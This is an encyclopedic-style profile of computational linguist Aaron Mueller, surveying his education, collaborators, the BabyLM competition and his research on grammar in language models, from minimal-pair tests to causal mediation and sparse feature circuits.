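# Aaron Mueller: career and research, from grammar in language models to interpretability

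## Education, posts, collaborators and honors

Aaron Mueller is an assistant professor of computer science at Boston University who studies the inner workings of language models, especially how they handle grammar. His best-known work includes sparse feature circuits, a method for tracing which parts of a model produce a given behavior. He helps run BabyLM, a competition to train models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears, and he co-wrote MIB, a benchmark for comparing methods that explain models.

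A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict words or pieces of words from their context. As the network processes a sentence, each part computes numbers, called activations, and passes them to later parts until the last layer produces a probability for every possible next word. Nobody programs rules of grammar into the network, and the activations aren't labeled, so a model can use a language well with its developers understanding little about how it does so. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behavior by what happens inside it.

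Some of Mueller's experiments are behavioral tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, a researcher might enter "the keys to the cabinet" and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". A correct answer doesn't show how the model produced it. To investigate that, a researcher can intervene by changing an activation and measuring how the output changes. In activation patching, as Haklay, Prakash and colleagues define it in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), the researcher replaces what one component computed for one input with what it computed for another. If a value from "the key to the cabinet" makes the model switch to "is", that component helps carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

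### Kentucky and Johns Hopkins

Mueller earned two bachelor's degrees, in computer science and linguistics, from the University of Kentucky in May 2018, according to his Boston University faculty profile, *Aaron Mueller, PhD*. He wrote on his homepage around 2024 that his undergraduate thesis was on machine translation for French dialects with little training text. Ramakanth Kavuluru and Mark Richard Lauersdorf advised the thesis.

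He then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in computer science at Johns Hopkins University, where some of his first papers continued the translation work. With David Yarowsky and others, he used translations of the Bible, which line up verse by verse, to train translation models on up to 1,107 source languages. Adding languages often improved the translations, but adding too many made them worse, and the best number depended on the source language.

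His doctoral advisers at the university's Center for Language and Speech Processing were Tal Linzen and Mark Dredze. His dissertation was about the syntactic abilities that language models learn in training, covering both how the models behave and how they work internally. Linzen directs the Computation and Psycholinguistics Lab, which has ties to New York University and Johns Hopkins and lists Mueller among its alumni. That probably explains why Mueller was a visiting academic at New York University's Center for Data Science from August 2021 to August 2023, while he was a Johns Hopkins student.

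He seems to have finished the doctorate in mid-2023. *How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) still listed his affiliation as Johns Hopkins that July. His speaker profile on Underline, a site for conference talks, (*Aaron Mueller*) describes him as a recent graduate with an upcoming postdoc.

During his doctorate, Mueller also interned at Amazon Web Services and Meta, where he worked on making language processing more efficient. Two of his papers from these years are on that topic, and both address few-shot learning, in which a model has to learn a task from a handful of examples. In the 2022 paper, he and his co-authors gave a model extra training on sentences paired with the names of their categories, because a name like "book a flight" indicates much about which sentences belong in the category. The 2023 method looks up solved examples similar to the one at hand, so that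 a smaller model can use outside knowledge, and it can train on a single graphics processor.

### The postdoc and Boston University

Mueller did his postdoc on a single Zuckerman fellowship with two hosts, David Bau at Northeastern University in Boston and Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion in Israel. He worked on interpretability and robustness, meaning whether a model keeps working when its inputs differ from those it trained on. He had already worked with Belinkov and Linzen on *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues, 2021), which looked for the neurons behind subject-verb agreement.

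On May 24, 2024, Mueller announced on X that he would join Boston University as an assistant professor in fall 2025. He began recruiting doctoral students for a new lab there in October 2024. Boston University published his department profile, *Aaron Mueller* (2025), on September 16, 2025. He also holds a courtesy appointment in data science, according to *Machine Learning and Friends Lunch*, UMass Amherst's notice for a talk he gave there. Lang (2025), in *Kempner Institute Welcomes Yonatan Belinkov and Daphna Weinshall as Visiting Scholars*, announced that Belinkov would spend 2025–26, Mueller's first year on the faculty, nearby at Harvard's Kempner Institute.

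In the call for students, Mueller said the lab aims to understand, improve and precisely control how language systems learn and use language. In the talk at UMass Amherst, he argued that people take in a sentence word by word and sometimes have to revise their reading of it, yet most interpretability methods treat a model's mechanisms as fixed. One of his examples was the garden-path sentence, which leads the reader to a wrong first interpretation (the classic one is "the horse raced past the barn fell"). In a 2026 paper, Mueller and two Boston University colleagues thanked the members of the university's "BAAIGL lab" for comments. It is unclear from the acknowledgment whether that is Mueller's group or a neighboring one.

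### A recent example: how models translate

In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), Mueller returned to the subject of his undergraduate thesis. The paper combines behavioral tests with interventions. He and his coauthors asked whether a language model has separate machinery for each pair of languages it translates between, and hypothesized that it mostly doesn't. On this view, the model converts the source sentence into an internal representation that isn't specific to any language, then generates the target sentence from it using the same machinery it uses for ordinary text.

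They began with behavior. If the hypothesis holds, a model's skill in each language taken alone should predict how well it translates between them. For 18 languages they scored two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, on translation and on tasks within a single language, and fitted a simple formula:

translation score = a × (source-language skill) + b × (target-language skill) + c

When skill was measured by accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions, the formula explained 74% of the variation in translation scores for Llama and 51% for Aya. Adding the product of the two skills, to capture any effect specific to the pair, raised Llama's figure by 0.2 percentage points and left Aya's unchanged. Skill at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences explained much less of the variation (29% for Llama and 24% for Aya), largely because scores in many languages were already near the maximum.

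The hypothesis predicts this correlation, but the correlation could have another cause. The model would probably do well on both the questions and the translations in a language with plenty of training text, even if it used different mechanisms for each.

The team looked at attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another, and estimated how much each head raised the probability of the correct translation. The top heads were largely the same across 56 translation directions among eight languages. For each target language, the team then replaced the output of each of the top ten heads with its average and had the model translate again. Scores fell in all eight languages and in both models, by roughly twice as much as when they disabled random heads in the same layers. Disabling the same ten heads also weakened the models' preference for right answers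 over wrong ones on the multiple-choice questions, again by more than disabling random heads did.

The alternative explanation is much less plausible here, since the same components affect both tasks. But the effect on the grammaticality test was smaller, and Brinton and colleagues concede that the heads are not fully independent of the task. Oddly, their conclusion describes the overlap in terms of grammar, even though that is where their evidence for it is weakest.

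In their last experiment, they gave Llama further training on Xhosa, a language it knew poorly, using either paired Xhosa and English sentences or unpaired text that was four-fifths Xhosa. Llama's Xhosa-to-English score on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, rose from 16.84 to 24.88 with the paired sentences and to 24.81 with the unpaired text. For a smaller model, TinyAya-3B, unpaired text gave 73% of the benefit of paired sentences. This is the paper's most practical result for languages with little translated text. It applies to models that have already had their main training, which may have included translated text.

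### Collaborators

Linzen has worked with Mueller the longest. In their first joint paper, in 2019, they examined whether bigger networks and more text improve a model's syntax. They later studied grammatical agreement in several languages and the conditions under which models learn sentence structure. Mueller's papers with Dredze include one on topic models, which sort documents by subject, and one introducing Bernice, a multilingual model that the team trained on 2.5 billion tweets.

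Mueller did much of the interpretability work with Belinkov and Bau. The three developed sparse feature circuits in 2024 with Samuel Marks, Can Rager and Eric Michaud. They also wrote a 48-page survey of the field with ten others, and the Technion lists it in the March 2026 issue of the journal *Computational Linguistics*. Tal Haklay of the Technion worked with Mueller and Belinkov on circuits (the parts of a network's computation that account for a behavior) that specify where in a sentence each step happens. She later led the study of AI agents that carry out interpretability experiments. Dana Arad, Mueller and Belinkov studied how to choose which internal features to adjust when steering a model's output.

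Jannik Brinkmann, now at the Technical University of Clausthal in Germany, was first author of a 2025 paper with Mueller on grammatical concepts such as number and tense. They found that models often represent these concepts in a form shared across many languages. This finding partly prompted the translation study, which Mark Crovella and Jacob Brinton of Boston University joined. The study is listed in the proceedings of EMNLP 2026, a leading conference on language processing, on Crovella's publication list, *Mechanistic Interpretability*. Michael Hanna worked with Mueller on garden-path sentences. Kanishka Misra co-wrote work with Mueller on whether surrounding text sways a model's judgments of grammar and on how a model extends a new fact about birds to sparrows.

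### Honors, funding and workshops

At Kentucky, Mueller was a Gaines Fellow and a Patterson Scholar. A Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation supported his doctoral studies.

His biography at UMass Amherst credits his work with awards at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, and at TMLR, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It does not name the papers, but his homepage narrows the field. There, the news of an outstanding paper award follows soon after a notice of four papers at ACL in Toronto, which took place in July 2023. The winner was therefore probably one of these:

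- the study of surrounding text and grammar judgments
- the paper with Linzen on how syntax emerges in training
- the few-shot method that looks up solved examples
- a survey of what researchers in the field believe, whose respondents split evenly on whether language models understand language

The TMLR award is most likely for the report on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. According to the homepage, the journal featured the report.

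Mueller also has a research grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving supported *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a researcher can adjust one concept inside a model without disturbing others.

Mueller is a regular organizer of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analyzing and interpreting neural networks that process language, and he co-edited its proceedings in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 workshop included a contest based on MIB that compared methods for locating a model's mechanisms. BabyLM began with a call he posted in January 2023. The *New York Times* covered the competition that year, and by 2025 it had grown into its own workshop.

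## Behavioral tests of what language models learn about grammar

Mueller's early studies of grammar rely on behavioral tests. Their basic tool is the minimal pair: two sentences that differ in as little as one word, one grammatical and one not. Linguists have long asked native speakers which sentence in such a pair sounds better. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so a researcher can run the same test by comparing two numbers. Take this pair:

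- The farmer near the parents smiles.
- The farmer near the parents smile.

A model that reads from left to right computes a sentence's probability by multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it. The first five words are identical here, so they cancel out. Leaving aside the full stop, the model passes if

P(smiles | The farmer near the parents) > P(smile | The farmer near the parents)

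Accuracy is the share of pairs that the model passes, and guessing gives 50%. The plural noun "parents" makes this pair harder than "the author laughs", because a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets it wrong.

### Bigger networks, more text, more languages

By 2019, language models passed most easy pairs and failed many hard ones, and it was unclear whether larger networks or more training text would fix that. To find out, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen trained 125 LSTMs, networks that read one word at a time, for *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (2019). They combined five network sizes (100 to 1,600 units per layer) with five amounts of Wikipedia text (2 to 80 million words), and repeated each combination on five samples of text.

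When the verb came right after its subject, networks trained on at least 10 million words averaged above 99% accuracy. They did much worse on sentences like "the movie that the guards like has drama", where a clause with its own plural subject separates "movie" from "has". The larger networks reached only about 80% on sentences with such clauses, and accuracy leveled off around 70% if the word "that" was missing. Using more than 400 units per layer didn't help, nor did increasing the training data from 40 to 80 million words.

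The team then estimated how much text the networks would need. If each doubling of the text removes a fraction r of the errors, an error rate e falls to e(1 − r)^k after k doublings. They took r from the step between 20 and 40 million words, which had brought the largest improvement apart from the first increase. Even so, every construction on which the networks still trailed people would have required more than 10 billion words, and most would have required trillions to reach 99.99% accuracy. Van Schijndel and colleagues concluded that learning grammar from a realistic amount of text might require networks with grammatical structure built in, or explicit training in syntax.

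That evidence was all from English. In *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020), Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues introduced CLAMS, a set of agreement tests in five languages. They generated the sentences from small hand-written grammars because real text often contains other clues to the right verb. They trained LSTMs on about 80 million words of Wikipedia per language, plus one model on all five languages together. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three columns of results are for the single-language models, and the averages cover all seven constructions in CLAMS.

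| Language | Simple agreement | Across a prepositional phrase | Across an object relative clause | Average, single-language model | Average, five-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 63 | 55 | 77 | 74 |
| French | 100 | 74 | 52 | 83 | 78 |
| German | 100 | 89 | 81 | 90 | 81 |
| Hebrew | 95 | 88 | 56 | 88 | 81 |
| Russian | 91 | 76 | 60 | 85 | 76 |

English, the language behind most earlier studies, had the lowest average score. The team suspected that richer word endings make sentence structure easier to learn. The ranking of the languages fits that idea perfectly if German is left out, but including German lowers the correlation to 0.4, and five languages are too few to settle the question. The five-language model did worse than the single-language models despite having five times as much text, so the languages seemed to interfere with one another.

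These results are now mostly of historical interest. LSTMs have given way to Transformers, the design behind most current language models, and the 2019 estimate looks far too pessimistic. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a Transformer called ELC-BERT that was trained on under 100 million words in 2023. It scored 85% on BLiMP, a collection of 67 types of English minimal pair, and the best entry that year was only about 3 points below the human score. None of this required built-in grammar. The comparison with the 2019 estimate is indirect, because BLiMP averages over many constructions besides agreement. ELC-BERT also trained on its text more than 450 times, or some 45 billion words in total.

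The interference between languages was not a general rule either, since Brinkmann and Mueller later found that newer models share grammatical concepts across languages.

### Word order or sentence structure?

A model can pass many minimal pairs just by tracking which short sequences of words are common. A harder test is to make it rewrite a sentence. Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, had models turn statements into yes/no questions. One type of training example was:

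- Statement: My zebras have amused some walrus who has waited.
- Question: Have my zebras amused some walrus who has waited?

The example fits two rules. One is to move the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "have") to the front. The other is to move the auxiliary of the main clause, which is the correct rule of English. Every training question was consistent with both. The team then tested the models on sentences where the rules give different results, such as "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten":

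- First auxiliary: Hasn't my unicorn that amused the yaks has eaten?
- Main-clause auxiliary: Has my unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks eaten?

A model that picks the second answer shows hierarchical generalization, meaning that it follows the sentence's grammatical structure rather than the order of the words. The vocabulary is deliberately odd so that the model is unlikely to have seen such sentences before.

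A small LSTM trained only on this task chose the right auxiliary in 11% of the English test sentences, and a small Transformer did so in 7%. When wrong, they had generally moved the first auxiliary. Models that had already trained on large amounts of ordinary text did far better. T5 was right in 87% of the sentences, BART in 96%, and mT5, a multilingual version of T5, in 99%, though the multilingual version of BART was right in only 59%.

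The pretrained models were also much larger than the small networks, which could have explained the gap. To test this, Mueller and colleagues replaced the pretrained models' weights with random ones and trained the models on the task again. Their best accuracy on the English questions was then 40% to 50%, so most of the advantage came from pretraining.

Another worry was that the training text might have contained the answer. The team searched 118 million English sentences from mT5's training text and found 13 statements next to their matching questions, but none of these pairs distinguished the two rules. They estimated that mT5 might have seen about two pairs that did in all its English text.

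In a long-running debate in linguistics, Noam Chomsky and others have argued that children must be born with a bias toward hierarchical rules, because what they hear is also consistent with simpler rules. These models started without this bias and acquired it from text. An obvious objection is that they had seen far more text than any child hears.

Mueller and Linzen addressed that objection in 2023 with the same kind of test. They first compared versions of T5 that differed in one dimension at a time to find out which parts of a model's design matter. Depth, the number of layers, mattered most. For a comparable increase in parameters, adding layers improved accuracy about three times as much as widening the feed-forward layers and about five times as much as enlarging the embeddings. Depth may help because each layer can combine the phrases that the previous layer built, though the experiment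 didn't test this explanation.

They then trained small T5-style models from scratch on different kinds of text. After 5 million words of transcribed speech to children, a model chose the right auxiliary 73% of the time. Models of the same design trained on 100 million words reached 67% with web text and only 27% with Wikipedia. With Wikipedia, it took around a billion words to get well past 50%. By the BabyLM organizers' figures, a child hears 5 million words in roughly one or two years. This weakens the objection considerably, at least for one construction in one language.

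Simply adding the child-directed speech to the Wikipedia or web text didn't help. Mueller and Linzen suggested training on the simple language first and moving to harder text once the model had learned sentence structure.

### How context changes the results

Most minimal-pair tests present each sentence on its own, but models train on long stretches of text. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) put up to about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of other sentences before each pair. They tested GPT-2 and five sizes of OPT, a family of models from Meta.

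Unrelated Wikipedia sentences had almost no effect on accuracy. Grammatical sentences with the same construction as the test pair raised it by up to 20 percentage points. Ungrammatical sentences with the same error lowered it sharply, by more than 70 points for the largest model, OPT 6.7B. Sentences with other kinds of errors lowered that model's accuracy by at most about 20 points. Overlap in vocabulary didn't explain the pattern.

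After the 70-point drop, the model scored far below the 50% or so expected from a model that couldn't tell the sentences apart, so it was systematically picking the ungrammatical sentence. The drop therefore doesn't show a loss of grammatical knowledge. Sinha and colleagues think the models had learned from the context which kind of sentence to expect. If so, a standard BLiMP score measures a model's preference in one particular setting, and that preference can reverse in another.

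This ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Mueller, Webson and colleagues used it in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) to repeat the question-formation test on ten large models, including GPT-4, PaLM and Llama 2. They gave each model up to eight examples that fit both rules, followed by a sentence for which the rules give different answers. They also had the models change verbs from past to present tense, which tests agreement in a similar way.

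Eight of the ten models learned the tasks, but they varied widely on sentences where the rules give different answers. Size didn't explain the differences. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on question formation, and the best of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models was one trained on a lot of computer code. Mueller and colleagues suggest that code teaches models about nested structure. That's plausible, but CodeLlama was also trained on 500 billion more tokens than Llama 2 and received extra training on instructions, and OpenAI disclosed little about its models. Training on code gave no clear advantage in a separate test of whether one sentence follows from another.

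On that separate test, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, led GPT-3 to answer "yes" most of the time. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 2% on pairs where the first sentence did not imply the second, and rose from 56% to 99% on pairs where it did. A tester who looked only at the second kind of pair would have seen an improvement. All ten models are now several generations old, so their rankings matter less than the finding that familiar examples can hide this kind of failure.

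### BabyLM

Entrants to the BabyLM competition may train their models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Mueller was one of the five primary organizers of the first round and built the software that scores the entries.

The organizers favor such small models partly because children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Warstadt and colleagues argue that results from a model with a similar amount of input are more likely to apply to people. Researchers can also add one part of a child's experience, such as vision, and see whether it helps. The organizers also argue that small models make new designs inexpensive to try and let universities take part in research that otherwise requires a large company's budget.

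The practical arguments seem stronger so far. A study by Steuer and colleagues, one of the 2023 entries, found that models with better benchmark scores were no better at predicting measures of human language processing. A model can therefore get closer to human accuracy without becoming a better account of how people read.

ELC-BERT won both text-only tracks in 2023. Its main novelty was giving each layer a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers. It scored 0.74 overall, compared with 0.71 for Llama 2, which had trained on about two trillion tokens. The lead came mostly from a test of whether models favor grammatical cues over superficial ones. The two models scored nearly the same on BLiMP, and Llama 2 scored higher on general language understanding. A third track also allowed non-text material, and its winner, Contextualizer, recombined chunks of the training text into new samples.

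The most popular idea that year was curriculum learning, which orders the training material from easy to hard, much as children meet simpler language first. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried it, sorting text by measures such as sentence length, word frequency and grammatical complexity, and most saw no consistent gain. One team tested many curricula, found no widespread improvement, and won an award for the negative result. Mueller and Linzen's suggestion is a little different, since it switches text only once the model has learned sentence structure, but these results don't make it look promising.

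In 2024 entrants could bring their own text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-BERT, which trains on both predicting the next word and filling in hidden words, won both text tracks. It came within 2.5 points of people on BLiMP. It did far worse on a test of basic world knowledge, scoring 58.4% where guessing gives 50%, but this was the best score of any entry. Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach, and its estimated effect was negative, though just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The category for models that learn from both images and text had no winner, because no entry beat the organizers' baselines.

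Mueller and colleagues also found that entries with more computing power tended to score higher. This undercut two of the competition's aims, since no child hears the same sentence hundreds of times and a small research group can't afford to train that way. For 2025 the organizers therefore capped total reading, repeats included, at one billion words, or 100 million in the smallest track. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, describe three quite different winners:

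- a diffusion model, which generates text by gradually refining it
- a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each input
- a model that learned by reinforcement from interaction with a larger "teacher" model

As before, curriculum learning was the most common approach, and the most effective entries changed the model's design or its training task. The organizers also added tests of how well a model predicts reading times and the order in which children learn words. These tests address the gap that Steuer's team found.

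### What the outputs leave open

A well-chosen behavioral test can sometimes narrow down how a model works. In their 2022 experiments, Mueller and colleagues trained mT5 to turn English sentences into the passive and then tested it on German ones. The model moved the correct noun to the front, but inserted the English words "was" and "by" and kept English word order. They concluded that it had learned a series of steps rather than a general link between active and passive sentences. This conclusion depends on mT5 representing English and German structure in the same way, which its outputs can't confirm.

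The in-context study had the same limit. A model that moves the wrong auxiliary might represent the sentence's structure correctly but rely on something simpler when it answers, or it might not represent the structure at all and get other sentences right through shortcuts. The outputs would be the same in either case. Mueller and colleagues recommended examining the models' internal mechanisms to find out which it is, but outside researchers couldn't do this with the GPT and PaLM models in the study because the weights weren't public.

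## Interventions that trace how a model produces its output

Mueller and his co-authors used causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, to find out which parts of a model produce the right verb. A medical researcher might use this method to estimate how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks comes from lowering blood pressure. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the input, and the outcome is the resulting change in the output. The mediator, which corresponds to blood pressure, is an internal component such as a neuron (a single number in a layer's activations).

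Finlayson and colleagues applied the method to subject-verb agreement in 2021, mainly in GPT-2. For a prompt with a singular subject, they computed the ratio

y = P(plural verb | prompt) / P(singular verb | prompt)

which is below 1 if the model favors the correct verb. They then set one neuron to the value it takes when the subject is plural, without changing the prompt. The neuron's indirect effect is the relative change in the ratio, averaged over many prompts and verbs:

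indirect effect = (y with the neuron changed) / (original y) − 1

In an example with invented numbers, a model given the prompt "The mother behind the cars" assigns "approves" a probability of 0.020 and "approve" 0.002, so the ratio y is 0.1. The researcher then sets one neuron to the value it has for "The mothers behind the cars", and the probabilities change to 0.015 and 0.006. The ratio is now 0.4, so the neuron's indirect effect is 0.4/0.1 − 1 = 3. If the neuron were unrelated to grammatical number, the ratio would stay at 0.1 and the indirect effect would be 0.

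The team used six constructions, with 300 prompts each, and looked at the 5% of neurons with the largest effects in each layer. When the verb came right after its subject, the effects grew steadily toward the last layers. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues took this as a sign of two mechanisms, one for adjacent words and one for separated words. They found the same split in another model, Transformer-XL, but only one pattern in XLNet, perhaps because XLNet trains on many orderings of each sentence. The effects were close to zero in a GPT-2 with random weights, so the patterns come from training.

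Different patterns across layers are only indirect evidence of different mechanisms. The team also changed one neuron at a time, which can miss neurons that matter only in combination. They tried the same analysis on attention heads but got no consistent results, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still describes attention heads as largely unexplored in causal work on whether constructions share mechanisms.

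In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) found the same two patterns in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. The most influential neurons overlapped across languages in XGLM, which predicts the next word, but mostly did not in multilingual BERT, which fills in hidden words.

### Sparse feature circuits

It is usually unclear what an individual neuron responds to, so a list of influential neurons explains little. One neuron in Pythia-70M, a small language model, responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, but more strongly to any piece of text with a capital letter or a digit. Attention heads, which are larger units, often have several unrelated functions each.

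Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a project that Mueller co-led, therefore built their explanations out of features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or in other words a particular combination of neurons, that ideally stands for one concept. To find features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation x as

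x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ + b + ε(x)

Here each v is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of the activation the features fail to capture. Training penalizes both the error and the total activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with a few features out of many. The autoencoders for Pythia-70M had 64 times as many features as the activation had numbers. For layer outputs, only 54 to 108 features were active at once on average.

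For the 2024 preprint, Marks and colleagues had people rate how interpretable neurons and features were on a scale from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features 52.8. Among the units most important for agreement across a relative clause, neurons averaged 30.2 and features 62.3. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have given different scores.

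The method has four steps:

1. Run the model and rewrite its activations as features plus an error term. Because the error stays in, the model still computes exactly what it did before.
2. Estimate each feature's indirect effect on a score m, such as log P("are") − log P("is"). Measuring it exactly would take a separate run for every feature. The shortcut is to multiply the change in the feature's activation between the two inputs by the gradient, which is how fast m changes as that activation changes. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all features at once.
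3. Keep the features and error terms whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold gives a larger circuit.
4. Estimate in a similar way how much of an earlier feature's effect passes through a later one, and keep the strong connections.

The simple version of the shortcut underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so the team averaged the gradient over ten points between the feature's two values, which is slower but more accurate.

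The result is a circuit for the behavior. To test one, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every component is at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. On four agreement tasks adapted from Finlayson's data, about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Reaching half of the performance with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Removing just a few nodes from the feature circuits was enough to eliminate the models' ability to do the task.

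The comparison favors features somewhat, because an error term counts as one node but can carry a lot of information. Performance dropped severely when the team removed the error terms from the layers' outputs. The test also left out the first third of each circuit, since early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

Marks and colleagues then interpreted two small circuits by hand, for sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees has". In both models, some features respond to the number of the main subject and directly raise the probability of matching verbs. Other features respond to the boundaries of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, just before the main verb. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track whether its main noun is singular or plural.

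In Pythia, the circuit for prepositional phrases ("the secretaries near the cars") shared more than 85% of its features with this one. Overlap with the circuits for adjacent subjects and verbs was lower, much as Finlayson and colleagues had found with neurons. The two methods are quite different, so their agreement makes the split more believable. But the circuits had to be small enough to read, and each had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they explain about a fifth of what the models do on this task.

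### Removing an unwanted cue

In the slides for an April 2025 talk, Marks and colleagues wrote that a model generalizes only if it gets "right answers for the right reasons". They tested SHIFT, their technique for removing wrong reasons, on a classifier that decides from a short biography whether someone is a professor or a nurse. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could get every training answer right by learning gender. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

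Most remedies for this problem need training examples that separate the two cues, such as biographies of male nurses. With SHIFT, a person instead looks at each feature in the classifier's circuit, along with text that activates it, and switches off the features that seem irrelevant to the task. The team switched off 55 of 67 features in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. They then retrained the classifier's final layer on the same biased data, which is an optional step.

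The table gives accuracy on profession in percent. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Method | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random features off | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| Gender-related neurons off | 75.5 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 5.6 |
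| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier that had seen balanced data. The share of the Pythia classifier's answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 52.0%, close to chance. The neuron comparison did worse than SHIFT, even though the team picked its neurons using the balanced data, which SHIFT did not use. It did worse because the neurons that carried information about gender also carried information about profession. The concept bottleneck, which classifies a text only by its similarity to 20 keywords such as "hospital" and "dissertation", beat SHIFT on Gemma before retraining but not after.

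*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this task is too easy to show that autoencoders are useful. After pronouns and gendered titles were deleted from the biographies, a simple classifier trained on activations from an early layer of Pythia reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, without an autoencoder. With activations from the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, it reached 86.5%. Switching off just 10 features at the model's input, where activations represent individual words, also produced most of SHIFT's improvement.

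The post attributes the problem to the dataset rather than the method, and notes that later studies with harder data had promising results. That reading of the numbers seems right to me, since SHIFT did remove the gender cue, but a search for "he" and "she" would have done the same. A better test would use a cue that no list of words can capture, such as whether an answer is correct or merely flattering.

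### Circuits for behaviors nobody chose

Marks and colleagues picked agreement and gender bias in advance, but they also built a pipeline that finds behaviors automatically. It searches a large collection of text for passages where Pythia-70M confidently predicts the correct next word, groups those where the model's internal computations look similar, and finds a circuit for each group. This produced thousands of circuits, which the team put online without labels.

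One group consisted of sequences such as "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3", where the next number is 4. The circuit combined features that increment many kinds of numbers and letters with features that apply only to one repeated pattern. In another group, the next word was always "to". Pythia had one mechanism for words that "to" can directly follow ("asked to") and another for phrases with an object in between ("direct the user to"). A researcher looking only at the outputs would probably have treated each group as a single behavior. Marks and colleagues call evaluating these circuits an open problem, so the examples show what the pipeline can find but not how often it finds something meaningful.

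The approach depends on good autoencoders. Training them takes a lot of computing power, and whatever they miss goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* notes that the method needs several autoencoders in every layer and is difficult to apply to models larger than Gemma-2-2B.

The method also depends on people to interpret the features, and they may label the same feature differently. In the preprint's rating study, annotators often described a feature by topic ("text about politics") and overlooked grammar ("plural nouns"). This is a weakness because the developers tested the method mainly on grammar.

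### The case for plain neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the premise that neurons are poor units for circuits. They used the same agreement tasks on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found a circuit of about 200 neurons with near-perfect faithfulness. A circuit made of neurons needs no autoencoder and leaves no error terms.

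They attribute the earlier, much worse results for neurons to two choices. One was which part of the model to take neurons from. Each layer of a Transformer contains a feed-forward block, which expands its input into a wide hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, and mixes the results into a smaller output. Earlier studies, including *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had taken their "neurons" from this output. Using the hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The hidden neurons are probably better units because the nonlinear function acts on each one individually, which favors storing information in single neurons.

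Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated effects. They replaced the averaged gradients with RelP, a method that treats the network as linear around each input and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With this change, the neuron circuits were about as small as the feature circuits.

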